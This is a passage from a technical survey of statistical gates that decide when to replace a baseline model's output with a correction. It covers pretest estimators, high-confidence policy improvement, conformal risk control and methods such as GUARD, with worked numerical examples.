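With a perfect baseline, the gate removed 92% of the harm. It still accepted 35% of the corrections, which left an unavoidable error of 0.0027. The average error was about 0.008 for accepted corrections and about 0.047 for rejected ones, so the gate mostly filtered out the worst corrections.

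At δ = 0.8 the gate did slightly worse than using every correction, raising the error from 0.0857 to 0.0971. It refused 5% of the corrections, and the increase implies that these had an average error of about 0.41. That is well below the baseline's 0.64, so on average refusing them was a mistake.

In 20 dimensions, the gated estimator did not beat the baseline at any of the four values of δ that Zhou tried. With a perfect baseline in this setting, Zhou reports a 250-fold improvement over a model trained from scratch, but the baseline alone had no error. At δ = 1, the weighted average had less than half the error of the gated estimator, mostly because of the model trained from scratch, which had an error of 0.489 by itself. The gate could choose only between the baseline and the corrected baseline, and both had errors near 1.

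Zhou also tried two classification tasks, with accuracy in place of squared loss, so the theorems don't cover them. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the baseline was CLIP, a model that matches images to text. It got 59.4% right without training on the task. The corrected version got 59.8% with 100 labelled images and 66.7% with 2,000. For AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the baseline was the language model Qwen3-8B, which got 74.1% right. The corrected version got 75.2% with 16 labelled articles, 74.1% with 32 and 77.0% with 256.

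The gate never fell back to the baseline in either task, so these gains are evidence for the correction, not the gate. Zhou credits the zero start with keeping the correction harmless, but the way the network was trained could also explain why the gate never fell back. On the image task, training stopped early according to accuracy on validation images, and Zhou mentions no separate images for the gate. If the gate used the same images, it could hardly have fallen back, since training started at the baseline and kept a version because it scored well on those images. Some held-out sets were also tiny. A fifth of 16 articles is about three, so accuracy could take only four values.

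### How much harm a threshold allows

A gate can be stricter than Zhou's by requiring the measured gain to exceed some multiple of its standard error. Let s be the standard deviation of Δ across the held-out cases, divided by √m. If the cases are independent and there are enough of them, the measured mean of Δ is roughly normal around the true mean, with standard deviation s. Suppose the gate admits the correction only if the measured gain exceeds k standard errors. If the true mean harm is h, the expected harm is

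h × Φ(−k − h/s).

Expected harm is again largest at a moderate h. For k = 0, this is about 0.75s. The gate accepts a correction that harmful 23% of the time, so the expected harm is 0.17s. The gate can also wrongly reject a correction with a true gain g, which loses g × Φ(k − g/s) on average. The table gives the worst case for each type of error.

| The gate admits | Largest expected harm | Largest expected gain lost | Chance of admitting a true gain of s |
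|---|---|---|---|
| Any apparent gain | 0.17s | 0.17s | 84% |
| Gains above 1.645s (a 5% test) | 0.008s | 0.84s | 26% |
| Gains above 2.326s (a 1% test) | 0.0013s | 1.26s | 9% |

Suppose Δ for a drone's position error has a standard deviation of 2 metres over 400 independent held-out cases, so that s is 10 centimetres. Accepting the correction whenever it appears better then raises the expected error by at most 1.7 centimetres over the baseline. The 5% test reduces this maximum to under a millimetre, but it can forgo more than 8 centimetres of expected improvement by rejecting a correction that helps.

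These formulas come from research on choosing between an established policy and a new one. Tetenov's *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* weights the two kinds of mistake differently. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of this research, reports that the 5% test is the best worst-case rule for someone who counts expected harm about 102 times as heavily as lost gain. For the 1% test, the figure is about 970. If harm and lost gain count equally, the best rule is to admit any apparent gain, as Zhou does.

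A weight of 102 may suit a drone flying close to a wall, but few people would deliberately choose it for a weather forecast. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) makes the same objection with a medical example. Patients with a terminal cancer live one year on average under the standard treatment. A new treatment would either shorten this by two-thirds of a year or lengthen it by four years. A conventional test has a 5% chance of adopting the new treatment if it is worse and a 20% chance of rejecting it if it is better, so the expected losses are 1/30 and 4/5 of a year. Swapping the two error rates changes the losses to 2/15 and 1/5 of a year, which cuts the larger loss by three-quarters.

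The standard error has to come from the case-by-case differences. Suppose the baseline's squared errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the correction changes each of them slightly, so Δ has a standard deviation of 1. With 100 held-out cases, s is 0.1, and a 5% test needs a measured gain of 0.16. If the engineer instead computes a separate 95% bound for each method and requires the bounds not to overlap, the gain has to be about 3.3. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) points out that even the baseline may fail such a test against its own bound.

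### Collecting more labels

When the measured gain is inconclusive, the engineer can also keep the baseline for now and label more cases. In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) work out when this is worthwhile. Their rule is to adopt the new policy if the measured gain is large enough, reject it if the measured loss is large enough, and collect more data if the result falls in between. The cost of the data determines the width of this middle range. If more data are prohibitively expensive, the range disappears and the rule is to adopt the new policy for any apparent gain.

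They summarise the evidence in an "A-value", the cost of a follow-up study at which deciding now and waiting for its results are equally good. For a given standard error, the A-value rises as the evidence weakens. The p-value measures how easily chance alone could explain a result. For a given p-value, the A-value is smaller when the estimate is more precise, because any mistake still possible is then small.

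Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied the rule to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout of each. The median A-value was about $3,500 and the mean $310,000. Another study was hardly justified for most programmes, and a $500,000 follow-up would have been worthwhile for only three. The same reasoning applies to a correction whose labels cost money, such as full-view scans. For simplicity, the calculation ignores what the better option would have gained during the wait.

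### Pretest estimators

Statisticians have studied such gates for decades as pretest estimators, which use a preliminary test to decide which of two estimates to report. Giles (2014) traces the literature to Bancroft's *On Biases in Estimation Due to the Use of Preliminary Tests* (1944). A classic case is deciding whether to pool two samples when estimating a variance. Pooling gives a more precise estimate if the two populations have the same variance and a biased one if they don't, so the analyst tests for a difference first.

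Pretest estimators usually compute the test and the correction from the same data. Suppose the baseline answer is 0, the truth is θ, and X is a single measurement of θ with a standard deviation of 1. The rule returns X if |X| > 1.96 and 0 otherwise. Its mean squared errors are as follows.

| θ | Always return 0 | Always return X | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.26 |
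| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 25 | 1 | 1.02 |

A gate tends to perform worst where the evidence is close to its threshold. Testing first is worse than either of the simple rules at θ = 1, and it does worst near θ = 2, where the baseline is clearly wrong but the test misses this about half the time. *Adapting to Misspecification* (2023) finds the same pattern in a more general setting, where a fixed threshold of 1.96 gives the greatest risk when the bias is near 1.96 standard errors.

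The conventional threshold is also far from the best on average. For the variance problem, *Estimation of variance after a preliminary test of homogeneity* shows that the average relative risk is lowest when the threshold for the ratio of the two sample variances is 1. With samples of equal size, this is a test at the 50% significance level, so the analyst should act on any apparent difference in the expected direction, much as Zhou's gate does.

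### High-confidence policy improvement

Reinforcement learning has a stricter version of the held-out gate. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) wanted to persuade companies to let an algorithm adjust a policy already in use, such as a rule for choosing which advertisement to show. The user sets a minimum performance and an allowed error rate ζ. The probability that the algorithm proposes a policy that performs below the minimum must be at most ζ.

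1. The algorithm puts a fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It searches for a candidate policy using only the training set. It predicts from those runs whether a policy would pass the later test, and prefers one that would.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the test set.
4. If the bound reaches the minimum, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the existing policy stays in use.

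Thomas and colleagues reserve 80% of the data for the test, the reverse of Zhou's split, because a convincing lower bound needs many runs. The recorded runs come from the old policy, so the test estimates the candidate's performance by giving more weight to runs that the candidate would have been more likely to produce than the old policy was. A few runs can get very large weights, which makes the estimate noisy and is another reason to reserve so much data. A corrected estimator avoids this problem because the engineer can compute both the baseline and the corrected answer on every held-out case.

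Three lower bounds were compared. A concentration inequality makes the fewest assumptions but is very cautious. In 100,000 simulated trials with skewed data and a permitted error rate of 5%, it made no errors. Student's t-test assumes the sample mean is normally distributed, and its error rate came close to 5% with large samples. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, had an error rate near 5% throughout. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the concentration inequality produced an improvement from 900 runs, or from 400 with a more careful search for candidates, while 50 runs could be enough with the bootstrap.

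In the experiments, the minimum needed to pass the test was an estimate of the existing policy's performance. The test treated the estimate as exact, so if it was too low, a policy slightly worse than the existing one could pass. *Policy Learning with Abstention* avoids this by computing a lower confidence bound on the new policy's improvement over the existing one and adopting the new policy only if the bound is above zero.

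A later approach applies the fallback to parts of a policy. As *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes it, the new policy must copy the baseline's probability for any action that appears in the data fewer than a set number of times in a given situation, but it can differ elsewhere. The system therefore keeps using the baseline in rare situations even after it adopts the rest of the new policy.

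### Choosing among many candidates

Engineers usually train several corrections, and testing them all on the same held-out cases makes it more likely that a bad one will pass. Thomas and colleagues note that if two policies each have a chance ζ of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one does can be as large as 2ζ. Suppose 10 corrections make no difference on average and their measured gains are independent. The chance that at least one passes a 5% test is 40%, and for 100 corrections it is over 99%. The largest measured gain will also average about 1.5 standard errors among 10 corrections and 2.5 among 100, even though the true gains are zero.

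The simplest remedy is to choose the best candidate on one set of cases and test only that candidate on another, as Thomas and colleagues do with their test set. Another is to test every candidate at a stricter significance level, 5% divided by the number of candidates. This raises the required gain from 1.645s to about 2.6s for 10 candidates and 3.3s for 100. The chance of admitting any candidate with no real gain then stays below 5%, even if the measured gains are correlated.

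Opocher describes a rule by Chernozhukov and colleagues that picks the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimate. When applied to gains over a fixed baseline, the rule returns the baseline unless some candidate's lower bound is above zero, because the baseline's gain over itself is known to be exactly zero. The bounds must hold for all the candidates at once.

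*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) uses a looser standard because its aim is for many different policies to pass. It tests all the policies on the same held-out runs and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad policies among those that pass. If 40 policies pass at a 5% rate, about two of them may be bad. This might be acceptable for a system that tries many policies briefly, but a hospital that installs a single correction needs a limit on the chance that the correction is harmful.

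### Using the same cases again

The same problem arises when an engineer revises a failed correction and tests it again on the same cases. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance of at least one wrong pass would exceed 50% after 14 attempts. Revisions guided by earlier results are harder to analyse because they begin to fit the correction to the held-out cases, which are then no longer a fair sample for testing it.

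Thomas and colleagues ran into both problems in Daedalus, a version of their method that repeats the search as new runs come in. The original paper put the chance of admitting any bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2ζ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kζ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With ζ = 5%, the bound is 50% after 10 rounds and 100% after 20, at which point it guarantees nothing. Thomas notes that the true chance may be lower, but the rounds share training data, and nobody had shown that they behave like independent trials.

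Daedalus empties its test set each time it admits a policy. A variant, Daedalus2, keeps the old test runs so that later tests have more data. But those runs helped decide which policy collected the next training data, so the next candidate is tested on runs that influenced it. Thomas and colleagues recommend Daedalus2 anyway because they judge this bias to be small compared with how conservative their bounds are. In their simulations, it wrongly declared a policy safe in under 0.6% of trials on Mountain Car and never in the other two tasks. These results are reassuring for those tasks, but they don't restore the guarantee.

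Repeating the comparison is riskier when each accepted policy becomes the next baseline. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) replaces a self-driving system's policy whenever the lower bound on a candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance, and predicts that performance will rise steadily. But a bad policy that passes also lowers the standard for the next candidate, so small losses can add up. Also comparing each candidate with the original baseline would reveal such a decline.

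An engineer who expects to keep revising can divide the allowed error rate among the rounds in advance. For example, the first test could use ζ/2, the second ζ/4, the third ζ/8 and so on. These add up to no more than ζ however many rounds there are, so the chance of ever admitting a bad correction stays within ζ, provided that each round tests on fresh cases. Later corrections have to pass stricter tests. With ζ = 5%, the first correction needs a measured gain of about 2.0s and the fifth about 3.0s.

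## Gates that decide case by case within a harm budget

A designer who relies on a held-out test makes one decision for all future cases, which is too coarse if the correction helps in some conditions and harms in others. Suppose a correction to a drone's position reduces the error by 0.5 metres in open country and increases it by 3 metres among tall buildings. If 10% of cases are among buildings, the average error falls by 0.15 metres, so the designer adopts the correction and the drone's position gets worse among buildings, where it has the least room. If 20% of cases are among buildings, the average error rises by 0.2 metres, so the designer rejects the correction and loses the improvement in open country. A gate that could recognise buildings and apply the correction only in open country would reduce the average error by 0.45 metres in the first situation and 0.4 metres in the second.

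Such a gate uses the correction if a score s(x) exceeds a threshold λ. The score should be higher when the correction is more likely to help, but the designer needs a way to choose λ that limits the harm even if the score is poor.

### Setting the threshold by conformal risk control

Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos et al., 2024) sets λ using n labelled calibration cases that were not used to build the correction or the score.

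1. The designer chooses a tolerance τ and a harm budget α. An admission is harmful if Δ > τ.
2. The designer computes the score and Δ for every calibration case.
3. For each possible threshold, the designer counts the calibration cases that the gate would admit and that have Δ > τ. Call this count k(λ). Raising λ can only reduce it.
4. The gate uses the lowest λ for which (k(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. If no threshold qualifies, the gate refuses every correction.

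Suppose α is 20% and there are nine calibration cases.

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful? | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The rule allows 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 harmful admission. A threshold of 0.61 admits the five cases above it, one of which is harmful. Any lower threshold would also admit the harmful case at 0.61, bringing the number of harmful admissions to two.

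The extra 1 in the formula counts the next, unseen case as harmful, which matters most with few calibration cases. With α = 5%, 199 calibration cases allow nine harmful admissions and 19 allow none. With 18, the system always falls back to the baseline, even if every correction was harmless, because 1/19 is already above 5%.

To see why the rule works, put the new case in with the calibration cases, making n + 1 in all. Let λ° be the lowest threshold at which at most α(n + 1) of them are harmful admissions. The calibrated λ can't be lower than λ°, because the rule has already left room for one more harmful admission, and the new case can add no more than one. So if the new case is a harmful admission at λ, it is also one at λ°. But λ° depends only on the n + 1 cases as a group and not on which of them is new. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so the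 chance that it is one of the harmful admissions is at most α:

P(G = 1 and Δ > τ) ≤ α.

This argument holds for a score of any quality, but it requires that the score and the correction stay fixed during calibration and that raising the threshold never creates harm.

### The bound is an average

The bound limits joint harm, the probability that a correction is both admitted and harmful, not the share of admitted corrections that do harm. It holds on average over calibration sets, but a designer normally has only one. If the cases are independent, no two scores are equal, and the correction does enough harm for the budget to matter, the true harm rate of a gate calibrated on 199 cases varies around a mean of 5%. About 46% of such gates have a true rate above 5%, and one in twenty exceeds 7.8%.

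A related method, Learn-then-Test, makes the stricter guarantee that this particular gate's true harm rate is within budget with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. It starts at a strict threshold and loosens it step by step, testing each time whether the calibration cases rule out a harm rate above α, and it stops at the first failure. With an exact binomial test, 199 cases allow four harmful admissions instead of nine, and the gate needs at least 59 cases instead of 19 before it can admit anything.

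### How GUARD uses it

GUARD, Pham Cong and colleagues' system for frozen classifiers with missing inputs, splits its labelled data into three separate sets, each used for a different purpose.

- The source set supplies a second opinion. For a new case, GUARD finds the most similar source cases and averages their labels.
- The fitting set determines how far to move from the frozen model's prediction towards that average. It also trains the score.
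- The calibration set determines the threshold, and GUARD uses it for nothing else.

The score comes from a logistic regression that predicts whether the correction will reduce the loss. Its five inputs include the frozen model's confidence, the confidence of the neighbours' average and the distance between the two predictions.

The proposition behind GUARD applies the bound above to any score fixed before calibration. After calibration, GUARD may raise the threshold if the lowest-scoring admissions added little benefit on the fitting set. A higher threshold cannot add harmful admissions, so the bound still holds. The software is slightly more cautious than the formula because it admits nothing when α equals exactly 1/(n + 1). With a 5% budget, it therefore needs at least 20 cases to admit anything.

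### Harm and gain with nine frozen models

Pham Cong and colleagues tested nine pairings of a frozen model with a data set, removing inputs such as sensors, ECG leads or the sound from a video. They set the harm budget at 20% and counted a correction as harmful if it raised the loss by more than 0.05. The table compares the results of applying every correction, using GUARD's gate, and using a gate with random scores. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy, and harm is the joint rate. The last row combines three pairings that share one model.

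| Task | Gain, no gate | Harm, no gate | Gain, GUARD | Harm, GUARD | Gain, random | Harm, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in video | 6.7 | 33.1% | 5.1 | 10.6% | 2.9 | 13.1% |
| Emotion in conversation | 1.0 | 31.5% | 0.8 | 8.6% | 0.4 | 9.6% |
| Activity from body sensors | 18.3 | 27.9% | 17.8 | 16.9% | 14.3 | 20.2% |
| Events in video and sound | 8.4 | 30.0% | 8.4 | 17.8% | 5.2 | 18.3% |
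| Hand gestures from muscle signals | 9.2 | 12.5% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 8.7 | 11.9% |
| Diagnosis from heart traces | 17.0 | 23.9% | 16.5 | 15.0% | 14.4 | 18.0% |
| Drug–protein binding | 8.5 | 27.5% | 8.4 | 15.0% | 4.8 | 15.1% |

Without a gate, harm exceeded the budget on six of the seven tasks. GUARD kept harm within budget on all seven and retained 76% to 100% of the gain.

The random score also stayed within budget, apart from 20.2% on one task, which a bound on the average allows. The calibration therefore limits the harm even with a random score, but the score determines how much of the benefit is left. A random gate loses accuracy because it discards good and bad corrections in the same proportion. On the video-and-sound task, it kept 61% of the harm and 62% of the gain, while GUARD kept 59% of the harm and all of the gain.

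No gate in this comparison improved accuracy by more than 0.1 points over applying every correction. On these tasks, a designer who cared only about average accuracy could have left the gate out.

The choice between an average bound and a high-confidence one matters most when labels are scarce. On heart traces, with 40 labels for fitting and calibration together, GUARD gained 12.8 points using the average bound. A version using Learn-then-Test, which gives a high-confidence bound, gained 5.6 points but caused about a third as much harm. With all the labels, the gains were 16.5 and 16.1 points.

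When inputs are ambiguous, some harm is unavoidable and can use up the budget. Pham Cong and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 90% to an outcome whose true probability is 70%. Correcting the figure to 70% lowers the expected cross-entropy loss by 0.15 but raises the loss by 0.25 whenever the outcome occurs, so even a perfect correction counts as harm in 70% of cases. If every case were like this, a gate with a 20% harm budget could apply the correction in fewer than three cases out of ten.

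### Limiting harm among the admitted cases

Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, aim for the rate that GUARD leaves open, the share of admitted cases that come to harm. Their baseline is an expensive model, a random forest of 1,500 decision trees. The alternative is a single tree, which is cheaper to run and easier to inspect. The gate sees only the inputs and decides before either model runs, so each admitted case saves the cost of the forest. Here Δ is the increase in absolute error from using the tree, and the intended guarantee is

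P( P(Δ > τ | G = 1) > α ) ≤ ζ,

where the outer probability is over calibration sets and ζ is 10%.

For each threshold, the method counts the admitted calibration cases and the harmful ones among them. It then computes the Clopper–Pearson limit, the highest harm rate compatible with those counts at 90% confidence. It chooses the lowest threshold whose limit is at most α.

The proof has a gap because it relies on a rule for testing thresholds in a fixed order, which controls the error only if the search stops at the first failure, as Learn-then-Test does. The published algorithm starts at the loosest threshold and continues past failures until a threshold passes. Each failure gives another threshold the chance to pass by luck, and with about 300 calibration cases there can be hundreds of such chances. Searching from strict to loose and stopping at the first failure would fix this, but the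 starting threshold would have to admit enough cases to pass. With α = 20%, ten admitted cases are too few, even if none is harmed.

Whether any gate can meet such a limit depends on how often the alternative is good enough. Let π be the share of all cases with Δ ≤ τ, which Uddin and colleagues call safe. For the harm rate among admitted cases to be at most α, the gate has to admit safe cases at a rate at least

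(1 − π)(1 − α) / (π α)

times the rate at which it admits unsafe ones. If π is 16% and α is 20%, this ratio is 21. If π is 82%, it is 0.88, and a gate that admits everything would pass.

Uddin and colleagues tested strict and loose tolerances on 35 data sets, in which the tree and the forest predicted a neural network's accuracy from its training settings. When the tree had to beat the forest by a full unit of error, only 16% of cases were safe, and the gate sent none to the tree. When the tree could be worse by up to two units, the gate sent it 66% of cases, and 12% of those exceeded the tolerance. This is a modest improvement over always using the tree, which would have exceeded the tolerance in 18% of cases. At a tolerance of half a unit, the gate sent the tree 24% of cases, and 15% of those exceeded the tolerance, compared with 34% of all cases.

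The measured failure rates don't settle whether the guarantee holds. With α at 10%, the harm rate exceeded the limit in 7 of the 34 combinations of data set and tolerance in which the gate admitted anything, or 21%, about twice ζ. But a gate that admits nothing counts as a success under the guarantee, and 7 of all 210 combinations is 3%. The 21% matters more to someone whose gate admits cases. Small test sets also add noise to the measured rates.

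An alternative is to predict Δ itself, add a margin so that the true Δ falls below the resulting limit in 80% of cases, and admit a case when its limit is at most τ. With this method, the harm rate among admitted cases exceeded 20% in 57 of 102 combinations, and a more flexible predictor made the results worse. The method does limit joint harm, the share of all cases that are both admitted and harmful, to 20%. A harmful case has Δ above τ and an admitted case has a limit at or below τ, so Δ exceeds the limit in every harmful admission, and that happens in at most 20% of all cases. But these failures can be concentrated among the admitted cases, because the gate selects the cases with the most favourable predictions.

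### Limiting bad outcomes from the final decision

A budget can also apply to the final answer instead of to the change from the baseline. Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, start from a decision rule that people are reluctant to change, such as a clinical workflow. They define a violation as a loss of at least c, and look for the system that departs from the baseline as rarely as possible while keeping

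P(loss of the final decision ≥ c) ≤ ε.

They call the alternative decision the "fallback", the reverse of its meaning here, but the baseline remains the default in their system too.

If all the probabilities were known, the best gate would rank inputs by how much switching away from the baseline reduces the probability of a violation. This reduction is the probability under the baseline minus the lowest probability that any available decision could achieve. Every switch adds one disagreement with the baseline, so the gate should switch where the reduction is largest and stop as soon as the overall risk is down to ε. In practice, a model estimates the probabilities, and calibration cases set the cut-off with the same "plus one" rule as in conformal risk control.

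The earlier proof doesn't carry over directly because switching can cause a violation that the baseline would have avoided, so the number of violations may rise or fall as the cut-off moves. If the alternative decision never causes a violation, the count moves in only one direction and the bound holds exactly under exchangeability. Otherwise, Joshi and colleagues prove that for large n the risk is at most ε plus a constant times log(n + 1)/(n + 1). This weaker result requires independent cases, an alternative that meets the budget by itself, and scores that correspond to a real average reduction in risk. The constant depends on the unknown distribution of cases, so a designer can't compute the bound in advance.

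Joshi and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, with four possible diagnoses and four actions. Ordering additional tests never loses more than 6 points on their scale, so with c = 7 it never causes a violation. With a budget of 2%, the system met its guarantee, reducing violations from the baseline's 4% to 2% by switching in 6% of cases. But the average loss rose from the baseline's 0.53 to 0.63, because unnecessary tests add to the loss.

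With c = 4, no action is safe in every case. A different baseline had violations in 18% of cases, and the system reduced this to its budget of 10% by switching away from the baseline in 9% of cases. If it had chosen cases at random, it would have had to switch in 22% of them to reach the same rate. The average loss in this test also fell, from 1.23 to 0.81.

The same method can select which questions to send from a small language model to a larger one that reasons at length. With a budget of 30% wrong answers, the system sent 48% of questions to the larger model, compared with 63% for random selection, and used 19% less computation. The larger model was wrong on 23% of questions, so the exact guarantee does not apply, and Joshi and colleagues do not claim to have verified the conditions for the approximate guarantee.

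### Safeguards supported only by experiments

Some designs include a fallback and describe it in the language of guarantees, but have only test results to support it. One is a forecasting system by Xie, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Safe Residual Correction for Multivariate Time Series*. A linear model predicts part of the baseline forecast's error, and a small neural network predicts what remains. Four safeguards restrain the network:

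- The system accepts its correction only if it points in the same direction as the remaining error.
- A limit taken from validation data caps the size of the correction.
- For each variable and forecast horizon, the system uses the network only if it did better than the linear correction alone on validation data.
- The system returns to the baseline forecast unless the improvement on validation data exceeds a margin.

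The direction rule is the only safeguard that could protect every forecast, but it can't be carried out as stated because the remaining error depends on the true value, which nobody knows when the forecast is made. Xie and colleagues' proof that no point gets worse assumes that the direction is right (or that the correction is small compared with the error). Their argument for new data also assumes that the validation cases are a fresh sample, but the system has already used them to choose which corrections to keep.

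For one pairing, a linear forecaster on electricity consumption, Xie and colleagues report that the corrected forecast was at least as good as the baseline for 95% of the combinations of variable and horizon. The figure was 94% for the linear correction alone and 70% for the network without the linear correction. Removing any one of the safeguards lowered it to between 82% and 90%, so the safeguards do seem to work together. In the main results, which cover seven data sets and four forecasters, the mean squared error fell in 96 of 112 comparisons, by as much as 30%, and rose in the other 16, by up to 4%.

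*Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, 2026) describes a gate for language models that answer medical exam questions using outside documents, some of which contain planted errors. The baseline is the model's direct answer. Four other procedures produce alternatives, such as using the retrieved document or asking a second model to check the answer. For each procedure, 30 small models trained on resampled data estimate the probability that its answer is right. Each alternative's score is its average estimated gain over the direct answer, minus a quarter of the spread among the 30 estimates. The system keeps the direct answer unless the best alternative beats it by a margin and the spread is small enough.

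The one exception is that when the second model rates the document as trustworthy, the system must choose between the two procedures that rely on outside material, without applying the safety test. This helps when the direct answer lacks the knowledge needed, but it leaves the system exposed to any planted error that the second model misses.

In Zhang and colleagues' four tests with planted errors, the design overturned between 4.0% and 12.9% of correct direct answers, although they describe it as "preventing regression by construction". They chose the thresholds to maximise accuracy while avoiding such changes in at least 70% of the relevant development cases. This requirement is loose and guarantees nothing for new questions.

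Average accuracy across seven test settings rose from 75.0% to 78.9%. About five-sixths of the improvement came from one setting, where the questions were about research papers and the direct answers were right only 48% of the time. In another setting, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 68.2%, a difference of about four questions out of 85, which chance could explain.

A designer could fairly easily add a guarantee to this system with conformal risk control. The method requires that raising the margin never cause more correct answers to be overturned, which holds here because a higher margin can only return more cases to the direct answer. The designer would have to set the margin on fresh labelled questions and also apply it to documents judged trustworthy.

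### What the score should measure

GUARD's results suggest that the baseline model's own confidence, the obvious score for a gate, is a mediocre guide to when the model needs help. On the drug–protein task, a gate using the frozen model's confidence gained 7.2 points, compared with 8.4 for the learned score, and did slightly more harm. Low confidence may mean that the model needs help, but it may also only reflect ambiguity, as in the example of the two tunnels.

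The distance between the frozen prediction and the neighbours' average was more informative. Removing it cut the gain on the video-and-sound task from 8.4 points to 5.0. The type of model that combined the five inputs mattered much less. Pham Cong and colleagues tried a decision tree, a random forest, nearest neighbours and a small neural network, and none beat logistic regression by more than 0.2 points on any task.

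One of the five inputs is a flag for whether the two predictions agree closely. With more than 20 classes, its formula gives the same value for every case. When the flag was the only score, the gate could therefore only admit everything or nothing, and could not decide case by case. After calibration, it admitted nothing on the video-and-sound task and everything on the gesture task. Harm stayed within the budget on both tasks.

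A model's confidence can also miss a weakness in the measurements themselves. In GeoCond (September 2026), the geometry of the views predicted failures of pose (position and orientation) better than a 3D model's own confidence did. If two cameras are close together, their lines of sight to an object are almost parallel, so a tiny error in angle moves the point where they cross a long way. For an object 10 metres away, an error of 0.001 radians changes the estimated distance by about 10 centimetres if the cameras are a metre apart, and by about a metre if they are 10 centimetres apart. A gate with access to the camera positions can calculate this sensitivity without using the model's confidence.

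The score needs to rank helpful corrections above harmful ones, but it doesn't have to be a correct probability, because the threshold adapts to the score's scale. When Uddin and colleagues adjusted their scores to match observed frequencies more closely, the average mismatch fell from 0.18 to 0.06, but the share of cases admitted changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

### Why no useful guarantee covers every input

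A patient might reasonably want a limit on the risk for scans like their own, and not only on average. Written as a formula, the demand is

P(G = 1 and Δ > τ | X = x) ≤ α for every input x,

whatever the distribution of cases. If inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input ever recurs, a gate can meet this demand only by being almost useless.

To see why, compare a setting in which the correction is harmless with one that is identical except in a tiny region around x, where the correction always does harm. If the region contains one case in a million, the chance that 1,000 calibration cases include any from it is at most 0.1%. The calibration data are therefore the same in both settings almost every time, and they produce the same gate. In the second setting, every use of the correction in that region does harm, so the gate may use it there with a probability of at most α. The same limit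 must then apply in the first setting, to within 0.1 percentage points, even though the correction is harmless there. The region could surround almost any input and be arbitrarily small, so the gate can't admit corrections anywhere with a probability above α. It might as well ignore the input and admit them at random. If the limit applied to harm among admitted cases at each input, the gate could never admit anything.

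Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) studied this problem for prediction intervals in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*. An interval that must contain the truth with a fixed probability at every input, under any distribution, must be infinitely wide on average. They therefore considered a weaker requirement, that the error rate stay within α in every group containing at least a share p of the cases. The crude way to meet it is to reduce the overall error rate to αp, and they proved that no method can do substantially better.

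The crude method of tightening the overall budget also works for a gate. If harmful admissions make up at most αp of all cases, their rate within a group containing a fraction p of cases is at most α, even if they all fall in that group. But with α = 5% and p = 10%, the overall budget is 0.5%, and the gate needs at least 199 calibration cases before it can admit anything.

Harm within groups is easier to control if the designer names a few groups in advance. Pham Cong and colleagues removed a random selection of inputs from each case and compared a single threshold for all cases with a separate threshold for each pattern of missing inputs. On the emotion task, the single threshold kept average harm at 17%, but harm reached 29% for the worst pattern. Separate thresholds reduced harm for the worst pattern to 18% without reducing the gain. On the sentiment task, they reduced it from 24% to about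 21%. Each group needs its own calibration cases, at least 19 for a 5% budget, so the number of groups a designer can protect depends on how many labels are available for the rarest group.

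## Weighting the correction instead of switching it on or off

A gate that either applies or rejects a correction can return only two answers, and the true value may lie between them. A system can instead add a fraction w of the correction and return b(x) + w r(x). In the earlier drone example, the baseline was 101.5 metres and the corrected answer was 103.5. If the drone is at 102.3 metres, the full correction raises the error from 0.8 metres to 1.2, but half the correction gives 102.5 metres and reduces the error to 0.2.

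For squared error, a weight of w changes the loss by exactly

w Δ − w(1 − w) r(x)².

In the example Δ is 0.8, so half the correction changes the squared error by 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The second term never increases the error, so a weight of 0.1 increases it by at most a tenth as much as the full correction would. That increase can still be large if the full correction is very bad. A system that is never worse than the baseline in expected loss needs a weight that falls when the correction is bad.

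### The best weight depends on an unknown error

Suppose the baseline b is an unbiased measurement of one quantity, with variance V. Before the measurement, a model predicted the value m, which is off by e. The correction is m − b, and the weighted answer (1 − w)b + w m has an expected squared error of

(1 − w)² V + w² e².

The expected squared error is smallest at w = V/(V + e²), where it equals V e²/(V + e²). That is below V for every finite e, so with the right weight even a very poor prediction helps a little. If V is 4 square metres and the prediction is off by 1 metre, the best weight is 0.8 and the expected squared error falls from 4 to 0.8 square metres. If the prediction is off by 4 metres, the best weight is 0.2 and the error falls to 3.2. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) proves the same for noisy predictions. Its setting is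 a company that wants to use results from older, similar experiments to make the estimate from a new one more precise.

The catch is that nobody knows e. A designer who can at least put a limit on it can fix the weight in advance, because a weight of w beats the baseline whenever

e² < V(2 − w)/w.

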